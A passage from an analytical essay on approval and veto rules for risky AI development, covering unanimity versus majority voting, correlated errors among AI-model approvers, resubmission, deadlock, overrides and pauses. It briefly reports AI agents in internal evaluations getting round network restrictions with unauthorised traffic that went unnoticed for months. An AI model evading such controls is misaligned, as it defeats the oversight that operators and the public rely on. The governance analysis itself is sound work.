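False information can mislead even honest, independent approvers. In the last row, the operator supports one abusive request in ten with evidence so convincing that every approver treats the request as sound. If approval must be unanimous, this makes an abusive request about fourteen times as likely to pass. Giving one approver its own inspectors would help much more than adding approvers who read the same report.

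*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) found similar problems in simulations where several parties with private knowledge voted on changes to a shared model. Under a two-of-three majority, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. Unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct repair. It also let through a change that broke a real case, because the change fell within a gap in one party's data. A party that gave false information got past the other parties' vetoes because its false value still looked better than no change.

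The same work tested a rule under which a veto stood only if a test house re-measured the disputed cases. The rule resolved the conflicts, but the simulated test house always had the correct answer. A real one could make mistakes or depend on the operator for access.

Approvers may also share errors if they use similar AI tools. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated how far the models' errors coincided, on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for models that behave identically. Pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a median of 1.00, so asking it three times and taking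 the majority barely helped. If five regulators all consulted one model, requiring all five to approve might add little protection over requiring one.

Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when errors coincide more on bad cases than on good ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues' list of fifty precedents for saying no includes a similar Talmudic rule, under which the accused went free if every judge voted to convict, because a court in which nobody found anything to say for the defence had stopped looking for reasons to acquit. The models' tasks were much simpler than judging a training run, so the measured correlations may not carry over to real approvers.

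An operator may also submit the same request repeatedly. If the independent approvers judged it afresh each time, an abusive request would have about a 50% chance of passing within four attempts under a three-of-five rule, but only about 1% under unanimity. Real approvers would probably remember their earlier answers, but a rule against resubmitting unchanged requests would be safer than relying on their memory.

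### Ways out of deadlock

A time limit stops approvers from blocking a request by doing nothing if their silence counts as consent, but an operator can then withhold information until the deadline passes. The limit does not help the operator if silence counts as refusal. The researchers' charter allows 30 days but does not specify what happens if the committee has not decided by then.

Some dangers also take longer than that to understand. In 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got round network restrictions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Their proposal would let reviewers work without a deadline set by the laboratory, which protects the review but again makes endless delay possible.

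An override lets someone proceed despite a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording every override with a name and a reason, and publishing the record. They cite Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges say publicly whether a proposed law is sound but cannot stop it. Publicity may deter a careless override, but it comes too late if the harm is irreversible. A refusal only delays an operator that can override it. Giving the override to an outside body gives that body the final say, and the operator then has a strong reason to try to influence its appointments.

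A safe default limits what anyone loses while the approvers disagree. Under the fallback ruleset, for example, existing services could continue while frontier research stopped. But somebody must decide in advance what counts as safe, and better training methods may make even a small cluster dangerous. The default also affects bargaining, because a company with a profitable approved model could comfortably wait out a deadlock that kept its competitors' new models off the market.

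Another remedy is to let any one reviewer order a temporary halt, as suggested earlier, but require several to agree to end it. Suppose any of the five independent approvers can order a pause, three must agree to end it, and nobody changes their mind. A sound system then has a 0.33 chance of running without interruption, a 0.61 chance of resuming after a pause, and a 0.06 chance of staying off. An abusive system has a 0.84 chance of staying off. The same systems eventually run as under a three-of-five rule, but any one approver can give the others time to investigate.

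But a competitor or hostile official could misuse the power to pause, ordering one pause just before a launch and another when the first ended. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose keeping an emergency stop short, letting only an independent body extend it, and giving the laboratory a fast appeal. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in such arrangements.

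An approver may also be too timid to order a pause. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers over the bank before it collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require supervisors to record their decisions not to act and have others review those decisions. Too much scrutiny could push a supervisor to order pauses just to protect itself.
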